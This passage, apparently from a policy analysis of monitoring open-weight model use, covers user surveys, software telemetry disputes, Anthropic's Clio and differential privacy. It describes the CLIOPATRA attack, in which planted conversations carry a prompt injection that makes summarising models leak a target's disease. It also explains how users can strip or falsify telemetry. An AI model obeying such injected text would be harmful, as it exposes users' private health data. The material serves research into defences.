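The safeguards also had little effect. The largest single change was about four points. Removing all three protections would lower the baseline from 41.4 to about 33.8, and even the best-protected version fell below the neutral rating of 50.

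Users in Tran and colleagues' study disliked not being told, but those who were informed without being asked gave almost the same ratings as those who had consented. These estimates support a weaker conclusion than the paper's emphasis on asking people in advance implies.

The published results contain several errors. The researchers write that identifying details affected concern but not appropriateness, although their results table shows a clear effect on both. The table's appropriateness figures for China and the European Union repeat those for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake, so readers can't tell how location affected that rating. The evidence on anonymity is also weaker than the table suggests. The p-value for anonymity's effect on appropriateness is printed as below 0.001, but the estimate and standard error imply about 0.02. Anonymity's effect on concern narrowly missed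 statistical significance. These errors don't change the broad pattern that safeguards had small effects and recipients had no clear effect.

The survey also provides little evidence about open-weight models, because Tran and colleagues recruited monthly ChatGPT users, most of them on free accounts, and did not seek out users of open models. People who run a model at home to keep their conversations private might give even lower ratings. Users of a homework tutor may not know whether its model is open or closed, so their views could be much like the ChatGPT users'.

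### Why the recipient seemed not to matter

The recipient had no clear effect on ratings, which counts against the hope that users will give a university or a charity what they would refuse a technology company. A large average effect is unlikely to have been missed by chance. Within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, the rating for a charitable foundation lies between 2.2 points below that for a hospital and 2.4 points above it. When the purpose is studying AI's risks, the range runs from 1.7 points below the rating for improving the user experience to 2.5 points above it.

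This result is also awkward for Nissenbaum's theory, in which the recipient is one of the five things that make a flow of information appropriate. But the theory concerns how those five things combine. A hospital is a suitable recipient for a patient's symptoms when it is treating the patient, and an odd one when it is personalising advertisements. An average over every purpose can hide such differences. Suppose people rate a hospital 14 points above an insurance company for assessing mental health, but 2 points below it for each of the other seven purposes. The average difference over all eight purposes is zero, even though the recipient affects the rating for each of them.

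Tran and colleagues did not test combinations of recipient, purpose and type of conversation. They acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives. Each pairing of a recipient with a purpose appeared in only about 160 vignettes, enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. They have published their data, so others could test these combinations.

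Still, it is very unlikely that opposite effects cancelled out for all seven recipients and all eight purposes. Some participants may not have read the vignettes closely. The recipient, location and purpose all appeared in the first sentence, while consent, anonymity and identifying details each had a short sentence at the end. In a pilot, the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the requirement because it made the survey longer and less popular. Half of the final participants finished the survey, which included 60 vignette ratings and many other questions, in under 18 minutes. Careless reading would have weakened every effect, perhaps most of all the effects of details in the long first sentence.

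Another explanation is that users don't believe a recipient will keep the data to itself. If they expect every company and university to leak or resell data, they have little reason to care which one gets it first. When asked whether their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private, participants gave an average of 40 out of 100.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that the destination does matter. Participants rated their willingness to let a chatbot use their chat history at 62.9 for more personalised answers, 47.7 for improving search results, 32.6 for moderating their social media, and 26.6 for making their own posts more popular. The ratings differ by up to 36 points for the same history, far more than any safeguard changed ratings in the vignettes. The comparison is imperfect because these questions were about willingness rather than appropriateness, and the researchers added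 them after registering their plan. But the differences are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that users care only about safeguards.

The theory also helps explain what Tran and colleagues present as a gap between people's concerns and their behaviour. In the survey, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. These can be consistent, since patients also tell doctors things they consider very sensitive. Asking a chatbot about a lump is a different information flow from sending that question to an insurer. Some tension remains, because many participants also doubted that their chats would stay private.

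The survey suggests that users won't approve of a monitoring scheme just because a respected organization receives their conversations. Its operators would also have to tell users what they collect and remove identifying details, and many users would still disapprove. But the vignettes did not test the most trustworthy kind of recipient. Every recipient got the conversations themselves, and none was described as having promised to keep them confidential, delete them after a month or publish only totals.

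The appropriateness ratings also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 31.3. That much spread is possible only if at least a tenth of the ratings were above 50, and the true share is probably much larger. A voluntary scheme could therefore find willing participants, though, as with OpenRouter's discount, they might not be typical users.

### Preferences are not norms

A survey of what people like may not reveal what privacy requires. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about nine projects that apply contextual integrity to language models. They checked each project against four principles taken from Nissenbaum:

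| Principle | Projects that followed it |
|---|---|
| Privacy means appropriate flow | 1 of 9 |
| Norms determine what is appropriate | 0 of 9 |
| All five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 |
| Norms themselves need ethical assessment | 0 of 9 |

Most of the projects borrowed the five parameters but measured something else, such as how much "private" data a model leaked or whether it complied with a health privacy law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that laws and norms can differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but can still violate the stranger's privacy. Preferences can differ from norms too. Some patients might prefer their doctors not to report an infectious disease, but reporting it supports the purposes of health care.

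The same objections apply to the later survey by Tran and colleagues. Their vignettes never name the sender, so one participant may have imagined OpenAI selling the conversations and another a hacker stealing them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider an analysis inconclusive if a parameter is missing. They also warn against reducing the theory to a single parameter, such as a transmission principle that requires consent. By their standard, a rating of 41 doesn't show whether sharing the conversations would be right or wrong, and neither would a rating of 80.

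Some of the researchers they criticise had anticipated the criticism. One team warned that its own judgments of appropriateness might not reflect norms, and three deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of scope. Another answer is that Nissenbaum herself, in a 2016 survey with Kirsten Martin, used vignettes with only three parameters to keep them readable, though she acknowledged that a complete version would need all five. A survey can also get closer to norms by asking what people in general would expect instead of what the participant would like, as one of the nine projects did.

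Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that partial uses of the theory can be valuable if researchers describe them accurately. They propose that academics, officials, industry and other experts discuss and agree on the norms, then assess any new practice that breaks them. This would be more faithful to Nissenbaum, but careful people may still disagree, and a host eventually has to decide whether its staff may read a flagged message. The host can reasonably survey its users to find out whether they would feel betrayed, but it shouldn't treat a favourable result as permission to share whatever it likes.

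A host that lets a language model decide which conversations its staff may pass on could get inconsistent answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite their earlier finding that a model's judgment of whether a flow is appropriate can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. None of the nine projects controlled for either. The model might approve forwarding the woman's question about the lump, then reject it when the same choices appear in a different order. Asking in several ways and taking the majority answer makes this less likely, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

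### What differential privacy adds

Publishing a total raises the more technical question of how much it reveals about a particular user. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely changes if one contributor's data is added or removed. With this guarantee, the host's figure for conversations about breast lumps would look almost the same whether or not the woman had asked her question.

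The guarantee can serve as what Nissenbaum calls a transmission principle, under which the host may publish a total only if it reveals almost nothing about any one contributor. The theory has no formula for how much a total may reveal, so it needs a guarantee like this one to make the condition precise.

But the guarantee covers only one of the questions in Nissenbaum's test. Suppose a host publishes a figure showing that workers at a large factory ask about depression twice as often as other people. The figure may reveal almost nothing about whether any particular worker asked, but an insurer could still use it to raise the price of cover for the whole factory, including workers who have never used a chatbot. This would count as a harm under the seventh step of the test, even though the guarantee would still hold.

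The guarantee also applies only to what the host publishes. If the host's employees read every conversation to produce the total, they still know about the woman's lump, her mother's cancer and the secret she is keeping from her husband.

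## Why open-weight users and fine-tuners resist monitoring

Many people chose to run open models so that nobody else would have their conversations, and without conversations to count, nobody can publish a total. Some explain their reasons on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running and adapting open models at home or at work. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, and one researcher then closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments. Members said they valued reliability, privacy, hands-on experimentation and freedom from content rules.

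The researchers picked the posts with the most comments, which probably favours subjects that people argue about. A bank that runs an open model behind its firewall also has little reason to discuss it on Reddit. The study is therefore good evidence that these motives exist, but it can't show how common they are among all users of open models.

### What users and fine-tuners want to protect

Confidentiality is the best-documented motive. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments and a series of meetings, concluded that local use can be important for confidentiality in health care and finance. Tran and colleagues cite research on organisations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that adopted open models for similar reasons. Their caution has some basis,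 since the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in December 2024.

People who run models locally may also have more sensitive information to protect. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses Zufferey and colleagues' survey of 422 people, many of them European. Among the 277 chatbot users with complete answers, those who ran their own model reported sharing most kinds of personal data with chatbots more often than the others. They may share more because they feel in control, or they may run a model locally because their work is sensitive. Either way, a monitor that collected conversations would probably get more sensitive material from them than from ordinary chatbot users.

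However, local use is less private than it seems. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that a prompt can leak through the program's network interface or remain in its memory or saved files. Some users already suspect this. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small study of people using an open model to analyse research data. They accepted that local use should protect the data, but they couldn't check how the software handled it. Users like these also can't verify a promise that a program sends only harmless statistics.

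Fine-tuners may also have trade secrets to protect. An accounting firm's training set might contain years of client advice, which is confidential and gives the firm its advantage over competitors. Even a dataset's name could reveal an unannounced product. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the fine-tuning library TRL reports the type of training and the model's general design, but not dataset names, file paths or model names. It reports any private design as "other". These exclusions suggest that the maintainers expect fine-tuners to object to sharing such details, but they don't show how many would.

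Some users also want independence from vendors. Lee and colleagues found that some members had turned to open models because commercial platforms were unstable. Someone who left a service because the company kept changing it is unlikely to welcome a program that reports back to a company. *Ollama Enshittification* (2025), a blogger's complaint about the popular program for running models at home, lists unclear telemetry (usage data that software automatically sends from the user's machine to someone else) among early signs that the vendor is taking control away from users. This is only one person's view, and the blogger still considers Ollama one of the best ways to run large models locally.

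Members of r/LocalLLaMA also object to what they consider censorship by commercial models. Monitoring requires rules about what counts as misuse, so a company or an official would again be judging these users' conversations. Even users who do nothing illegal may mind this. Roleplay makes up over half of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic, and much of it may be lawful but embarrassing.

Two other motives have less direct evidence. One is fear of liability, because a log of a model's mistakes can help someone sue the company that kept it. The other is distrust of closed laboratories, which compete with open models and could benefit from evidence that those models are dangerous. For example, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a competitor's model. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues made little distinction between recipients of their data, but users of open-source software have sometimes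 objected strongly to particular companies receiving theirs.

A more practical reason volunteers refuse is that reporting takes time. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what they could measure, whether the norms of responsible AI applied to open-source work, and who in the chain should document a model's risks. These interviews can explain why model pages are often incomplete, but there are too few of them to show how often each reason applies.

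Safety tools create extra work for developers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. It says the lack of common standards makes safety measures slower and more expensive to add, especially for developers using open models, because most closed models come with some filters built in. The volunteer who made the clinic's medical model would have to test it, document the results and answer complaints, all without pay. Better privacy protection wouldn't reduce this work, but a monitor could by running the tests itself.

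### Why a developer can't make telemetry compulsory

Suppose a developer released a model on the condition that every copy report how people used it. The weights can't do this. As one user explains in the forum thread *I’ve been play around with ollama*, any telemetry would come from the runtime, the program that loads the weights and generates the answers, so the developer would have to put the reporting code there.

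Anyone with the runtime's source code can delete the monitoring code and rebuild the runtime. Only one person needs to do this, because others can download the result. Users who can't program can block the runtime's internet access or load the same weights into a different runtime. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only an approved program could open them, but then people couldn't freely modify the model, and it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Anyone who managed to extract the decrypted weights could also publish them.

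A user could leave the reporting code in place but feed it false data. Someone running a phishing operation could report only homework questions, and the developer would have no other record to check the reports against.

Clinics and banks would probably obey a law against removing telemetry, but a fraudster who is already breaking the law has little reason to comply. The developer would collect confidential data from careful organisations and almost none from the people it most wanted to find.

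Open-source distributors already disable telemetry in ordinary software. According to a Gentoo bug report, the Linux distribution's build of the audio editor Audacity has no telemetry. At Guix, another distributor of free software, Biscuolo describes a general consensus among maintainers that software shouldn't contact its makers by default. He says users can report such behaviour as a bug, and Guix can remove the program if nobody can fix it.

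### Audacity, 2021

Audacity is a free program whose code anyone can modify. Muse Group acquired it on 30 April 2021, and a few days later a developer submitted code for what he called basic telemetry. The blogger Amolith writes in *Audacity and the telemetry pull request* that the code would have recorded when people opened the program, which effects they used and what errors occurred, partly to estimate how many users Audacity had. The program would have asked for permission first.

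The proposal received more than 3,300 downvotes and over 1,000 comments from nearly 400 people. These commenters can't represent all of Audacity's users, and people who were content had less reason to comment. The project didn't know how many users it had. Some commenters objected that the program highlighted the "yes" button, so a user in a hurry might agree by pressing Enter. Others said the data would not be anonymous, despite the permission screen's claim, because each installation had its own random ID.

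Hackaday's *telemetry debate rocks audacity community in open source dustup* (2021) reports that users also objected to Muse Group sending the data through Google and the Russian company Yandex, even after the developers had clarified that participation was optional. This fits Nissenbaum's theory better than the ChatGPT survey did, because people who might have trusted a small audio project with a crash report didn't want an advertising company to have it.

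Martin Keary, who was leading the project, apologised and dropped the plan to add opt-in telemetry. ZDNet's *Audacity reverses course on plans to add opt-in telemetry after outcry* reports that Audacity would instead collect error reports on its own server. Keary also thought the team should have discussed the idea with users first. It had done so for its music program MuseScore in 2019, and he recalled much less suspicion then.

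In July the project published a privacy notice, which started a second dispute. *Another misstep for Audacity* (Corbet, 2021) reports that readers were alarmed by a statement that the company might collect data "necessary for law enforcement, litigation and authorities’ requests". Some of them started a fork, a separate version of the program, and promised it would contain no telemetry. This is some evidence that users fear legal exposure, though they also had other complaints. Corbet thinks that the spyware accusations were greatly exaggerated, but that Muse Group's earlier mistakes had led people to expect the worst.

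The project eventually kept two features, error reports and a check for updates. Libre Arts' *The audacity of privacy* (2021) explains that both send the user's IP address and basic details of the computer, and that Audacity said it would keep the address for 24 hours. Users could switch the features off in the official version, and versions people compiled themselves left them out by default. Muse Group also removed the passage about the authorities. Users therefore accepted, or at least stopped fighting, a much narrower flow of data to the people who could fix the program.

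### The Go toolchain, 2023

Russ Cox, a lead developer of Google's Go programming language, tried to design a telemetry system that open-source users would accept. *The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) proposes that the Go toolchain, which compiles and checks Go code, keep weekly counts on the user's own machine. A public process would decide which counts the Go team could collect. The system would be on by default but easy to turn off.

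When Cox announced the plan in *Go and telemetry* (2023), a message to a developers' mailing list, Jan Mercl raised the first objection within about half an hour. He liked most of the design but wrote, "Opt out is a non-starter for me". Many others raised concerns in a long public discussion. In *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one commenter argued that asking permission would largely solve the ethical problem. Another suggested that the software remind people to choose, or let them agree to telemetry until a fixed date.

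The Go team changed the plan, and the version accepted in April 2023 stores the counts locally and uploads some of them only if the user agrees (Findley, 2024, *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*). The published data are open to everyone.

Because the team asked users for permission first, it missed out on most of the data, at least initially. After the launch in October 2023, about 100 people turned on uploading, and almost none of their data came from Windows. The team then added a prompt to VS Code, a popular code editor, and showed it to 5% of the editor's Go users. By September 2024, about 1,800 people were taking part each week. If all of them had come from that 5%, showing the prompt to all the editor's Go users might have brought in about 36,000 people. But some had joined in other ways, and VS Code users were now overrepresented.

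Even this small sample showed that many situations the Go team had marked in its code as impossible were happening. Findley says a good number of the resulting bugs affected users, who probably wouldn't have reported them. He works on the project and clearly favours telemetry, but the specific bugs are stronger evidence than his enthusiasm. The team answered some of its questions without collecting data from people who had refused.

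### What people who run open models have accepted

Usage statistics are already common in software for open models, and some are collected by default. One example is vLLM, a program for running models on servers. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the data the program sends, including the type of graphics card, the software version and the model's general architecture, but no conversations. Users can see the data on their own machine and turn collection off in three ways.

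vLLM's collection of usage statistics hasn't obviously driven people away. vLLM (2025) reported that monthly downloads had grown from 6,000 to 27,000 during 2024, and that its GPU hours had increased about tenfold in six months. But some users may not know about the collection, so continued use doesn't prove consent. The participation rate is also hard to calculate, because installations with collection turned off send no data.

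Other developers have been more cautious. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes another program for running models, which collects data only when it runs in a container, a packaged environment common on servers. In *User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM*, arysef asked users of Nvidia's serving software for their opinions on a similar system while the team was still considering it, and whether they would mind the feature if they could turn it off. Audacity's developers might have avoided some of their trouble by asking users first.

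Such statistics can help estimate how widely people use a family of models, but they would reveal little about misuse. A Llama model with its safeguards removed has the same architecture as the original, so it would look the same in vLLM's data.

Some people go further and donate their conversations. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect and publish what people wrote, and gathered about a million conversations. ShareLM is a browser extension that lets users donate their chats with various models and withhold any they choose. Both collections show that some people will share conversations under clear conditions, but we can't tell from the number collected what proportion of people refused. WildChat also consists of conversations with a closed model, so its contributors may have little in common with people who run open models for privacy.

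Even people who willingly donate their conversations can reveal more than they realise. Tran and colleagues cite research that found passport numbers, health conditions and email addresses in large public collections of chatbot conversations. The maintainers of one such collection, ShareGPT, withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

People also file public bug reports, which expose much less because they can describe a fault without publishing the conversation where it occurred. But someone has to notice the fault and bother to report it. Many Go programmers evidently didn't, although they are better placed than most people to write a useful report.

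### Why donated data understate misuse

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a model and 1% of them misuse it. A project asks everyone to donate their conversations. One in ten ordinary users agrees, but only one in 200 misusers does, because the rest want to hide their misuse.

| Group | Users | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 10% | 99,000 |
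| Total | 1,000,000 | | 99,050 |

Misusers make up 50 of the 99,050 donors, or about 0.05%. Their true share is 1%, so the sample understates misuse by a factor of about 20, which is the ratio between the two donation rates, 10% and 0.5%.

With 50 cases, the usual calculation of sampling error gives a range of about 0.04% to 0.06%, which is narrow but far below 1%. Recruiting ten times as many people with the same donation rates would not help, because it would only narrow the range around the wrong answer.

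Pollsters often correct for this sort of problem by giving underrepresented groups more weight. The Go team could do something similar for VS Code users, because it has a separate survey of which editors people use. Correcting the misuse rate would require knowing how likely misusers are to donate, which nobody knows. Fifty cases would mean a true rate of 0.05% if misusers were as willing to donate as everyone else, but almost 5% if only one in 1,000 donated.

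Changes over time are no more reliable unless donation rates stay the same. For example, half of the misusers who donate might stop after news of an arrest. The project would then record half as much misuse even if nobody used the model differently.

Paying people might bring in more ordinary users, but it could widen the gap if misusers still refused. It might not even bring in many ordinary users. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, participants on average were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices for a subscription worth $200 a month.

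The donated conversations are still useful for questions that have little to do with why people donate. Suppose a fault like the clinic's wrong dose affects one user in 10,000, donor or not. About ten of the 99,000 ordinary donors would encounter it, which should be enough for someone to notice a pattern. Researchers could also compare two versions of the model using the same donors, or look for harmless questions that the model refuses.

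The 50 misusers' conversations prove that at least 50 people misused the model, and they may reveal a method of fraud that defenders didn't know about. But other misusers may use different methods, because the most skilled criminals are probably among the least likely to donate their conversations.

### The case for more monitoring, and the answer to it

People who want more monitoring can point out that letting users refuse it leaves the most serious misuse unobserved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists misuse that developers can't monitor among the risks of open-weight release. Someone who loses their savings to a scam never agreed to protect the scammer's privacy. On this view, other people bear some of the harm when users have the right to refuse monitoring.

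Waiting for clear evidence of harm is also risky. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but acknowledged that the evidence might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

Many open-model developers answer that openness is itself a safety measure. In 2023 more than 1,800 people signed a letter coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia that called openness "an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and how people use it. They would rather have many organisations build tools that anyone can inspect than leave safety to one central authority. Some of the co-authors work for Hugging Face, Meta or Mistral, which have a commercial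 interest in open models.

This is a good answer for a clinic that wants to make its assistant safer, but it is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can remove a filter without anyone else knowing. Compulsory telemetry has the same weakness, so its supporters would have to explain why ordinary users should give up their privacy for a system that fraudsters can disable.

The two sides have less to disagree about when monitoring concerns models instead of users. NTIA recommends researching what open models can do and measuring how far they lag behind closed ones, neither of which requires access to anyone's conversations. But to find out how often people misuse these models, researchers still need information from users or from the companies that run models for them.

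## Producing aggregate results without exposing conversations

A published total protects users only if it covers enough people to hide each of them and no person had to read their conversations to produce it. In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, published the first detailed design for a system meant to meet both conditions, called Clio. It uses language models to read the conversations so that staff don't have to.

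### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes five main steps. Suppose one of the conversations comes from the woman who found a lump in her breast.

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other personal details. The woman's conversation might become "The user asks whether a breast lump could be cancer."
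2. A program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts similar summaries into clusters.
3. Clio drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

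Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which even a small inference provider could afford.

Anthropic researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was 84% accurate on a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects made the test conversations worse. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate.

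To test Clio's privacy protections, researchers used a model to check 5,000 real conversations, and the summaries and cluster descriptions Clio produced from them, for private information. The model found it in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These results depend on how well the model recognises private information. It classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created the private examples by inserting made-up details, such as names and addresses, into descriptions. A combination of ordinary facts can also identify someone, and is harder to spot.

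### What outside researchers could learn from it

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the trial. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only the aggregate results.

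The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of donated ChatGPT conversations, where they could compare the answers with what people had written. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because people use Claude for different things. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

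Counting harms is especially unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions can make minor problems sound serious, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. The appendix advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" answer and not to use cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. A monitor could use open-ended clusters to discover kinds of misuse nobody had thought of, then count them with a separate question that has fixed answers.

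Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. It also acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out a figure it has withheld. For example, if a cluster has 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have had high frustration.

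### An attack with planted conversations

The Imperial team worked only from the published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker, who adds their own conversations. They call this the first attack on a system of this kind. They ran it on a local copy of Clio, targeting 100 invented medical conversations placed among 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

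Suppose the attacker knows a man's age and one of his symptoms, and wants to learn his disease. If Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker writes 49 that mention the same age, sex and symptom. Clio is then likely to put the man's conversation in the same cluster, bringing the cluster to 50. The attacker also puts a prompt injection in the planted conversations, which is text that a model may mistake for instructions. It is written to make the first model keep the wording intact and the larger model include the man's disease in the description. The attacker then looks for the description that matches the man.

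How often the attack worked depended on the models that ran the copy of Clio. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker got answers for 65 of the 100 targets, and 64 were correct. With Claude models, the attacker got 17 answers, all correct. The final privacy check did not help. In a version of the attack where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions across four families of models revealed a disease, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, partly because they contained no names.

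A larger dataset gives more protection. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues point out that even at 2%, or two people out of 100, each person exposed would have suffered a serious breach.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical. It analyses a random sample of conversations and announces the dates only afterwards, and its staff review the descriptions before release. If Clio analyses one conversation in 100, the attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation has only a 1% chance of being included. With the 2% success rate above, sampling alone reduces the chance of exposing a chosen person to at most one in 5,000.

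Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's details in advance, and that criminals already send Claude huge numbers of automated conversations. They also wrote a version of the attack whose results look like harmless requests for help with a paper, so human reviewers might miss them. One of the three researchers works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, and helped design the alternative described below. The attack is probably more dangerous for a small host than for Anthropic, because a host that analyses all of its few thousand conversations can't rely on sampling or a large volume of data to protect its users.

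### Differential privacy

Clio's protection depends on models following their instructions, whereas the guarantee of differential privacy is mathematical. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

In this formula, e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance, for example one in 100,000, for results that break the limit set by ε. If ε and δ are both 0, each result is as likely with the woman's conversation in the data as without it, so the result reveals nothing about her but is also useless. At ε = 1, including her conversation can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

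Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman asked about a lump. Ignoring δ, a result published at ε = 1 could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, while one published at ε = 10 could raise it above 99%. These are worst cases, and an actual result may reveal far less, but a promise of differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

The guarantee also weakens each time someone publishes another result about the same people, because the values of ε add up. A monthly report at ε = 1 amounts to ε = 12 after a year for someone who contributes every month.

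### How much noise a count needs

A program makes a count differentially private by adding a random number to it. This number is usually Laplace noise, which is as likely to be negative as positive and is rarely large. Its standard deviation is √2 × *k*/ε, where *k* is the most that one contributor can change the count. With one report per contributor and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. If the true count is 100, the published figure will be between 97 and 103 about 95% of the time.

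If one contributor may send 50 reports, the noise has to hide all 50, and its standard deviation rises to about 71. The same count of 100 could then come out as −50 or 250. Limiting each contributor to one report keeps the noise low, but a hospital with 50 wrong doses would then look the same as a hospital with one.

The right limit depends on whom the guarantee should protect. If a hospital wants to protect each patient, and each patient appears in only one report, *k* is 1 even when the hospital sends 50. But the published count could then reveal that the hospital had a problem. If it wants to hide that too, *k* has to be 50, and the count becomes far less useful.

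### Urania

Adding noise to a description is harder than adding it to a number. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio that avoids this problem by reducing conversations to keywords. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation, but Urania adds noise when it sorts the summaries into clusters and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and gives the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversations.

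The model that writes the description receives only words from the fixed list, so a planted instruction can't reach it. The guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions and puts someone's name in a summary.

Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's results. They counted the ε used for clustering separately from the ε used for keywords. The totals below also include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

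| Their label | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Urania's "high privacy" setting still allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely, and it loses most of the topics. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Some of the loss comes from the clustering method, so a better method might keep more topics.

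When a language model compared the summaries, it still rated Urania's above the simplified Clio's 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues doubt that people would agree. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio files this under Russian language support, while Urania files it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" isn't on the list of keywords.

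Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct, depending on the models, which is too unreliable for an attacker to depend on. At ε = 50, 58–100% were correct. Both settings protect privacy less than a real system should, so a stricter setting would probably give more protection than these results suggest. But the guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so at ε = 1 per conversation, somebody who contributed 50 conversations would have only the protection of ε = 50.

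*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image generation and editing, uses Urania to analyse people's written requests. It claims that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. This is too strong, because differential privacy hides what one conversation contributes but not a detail that appears in thousands of them. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a method intended to improve on Urania, and notes that existing methods mostly publish separate counts for each attribute. From such counts, a monitor could learn how many conversations involved a medical model and how many involved a wrong dose, but not how many involved both.

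### Adding noise on each device

Someone still has to collect the conversations, or at least the individual reports, before Urania or a counting program can add noise. People who run a model at home to avoid this collection could have their own machines add noise before sending a report.

Suppose 1,000,000 people each run a program that records whether an incident occurred, yes or no. At ε = 1, the program sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%. Nobody can be sure from a single "yes" that the person had an incident. If there were no incidents, the collector would still receive about 269,000 false "yes" answers, with a standard deviation of about 440.

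If 100 people really had an incident, they would add only about 46 to the expected number of "yes" answers, far too few to notice. To estimate the true number of incidents, the collector subtracts the expected false answers and divides by 0.46, which also raises the standard deviation from 440 to about 960. There would have to be about 1,900 incidents, or roughly one for every 500 people, before the estimate was two standard deviations above zero.

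Noise added once to the total would have a standard deviation of only 1.4. The extra error comes from not trusting anyone with the individual answers. Two other methods avoid most of this error.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a collector learn a total without seeing the numbers that make it up. Suppose three clinics had 3, 0 and 5 incidents. In a simple version, each pair of clinics secretly agrees on a random number, which one clinic adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel out when the collector adds the three altered counts, leaving the total of 8.

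| Clinic | True count | Random numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +417 (with B), +88 (with C) | 508 |
| B | 0 | −417 (with A), +250 (with C) | −167 |
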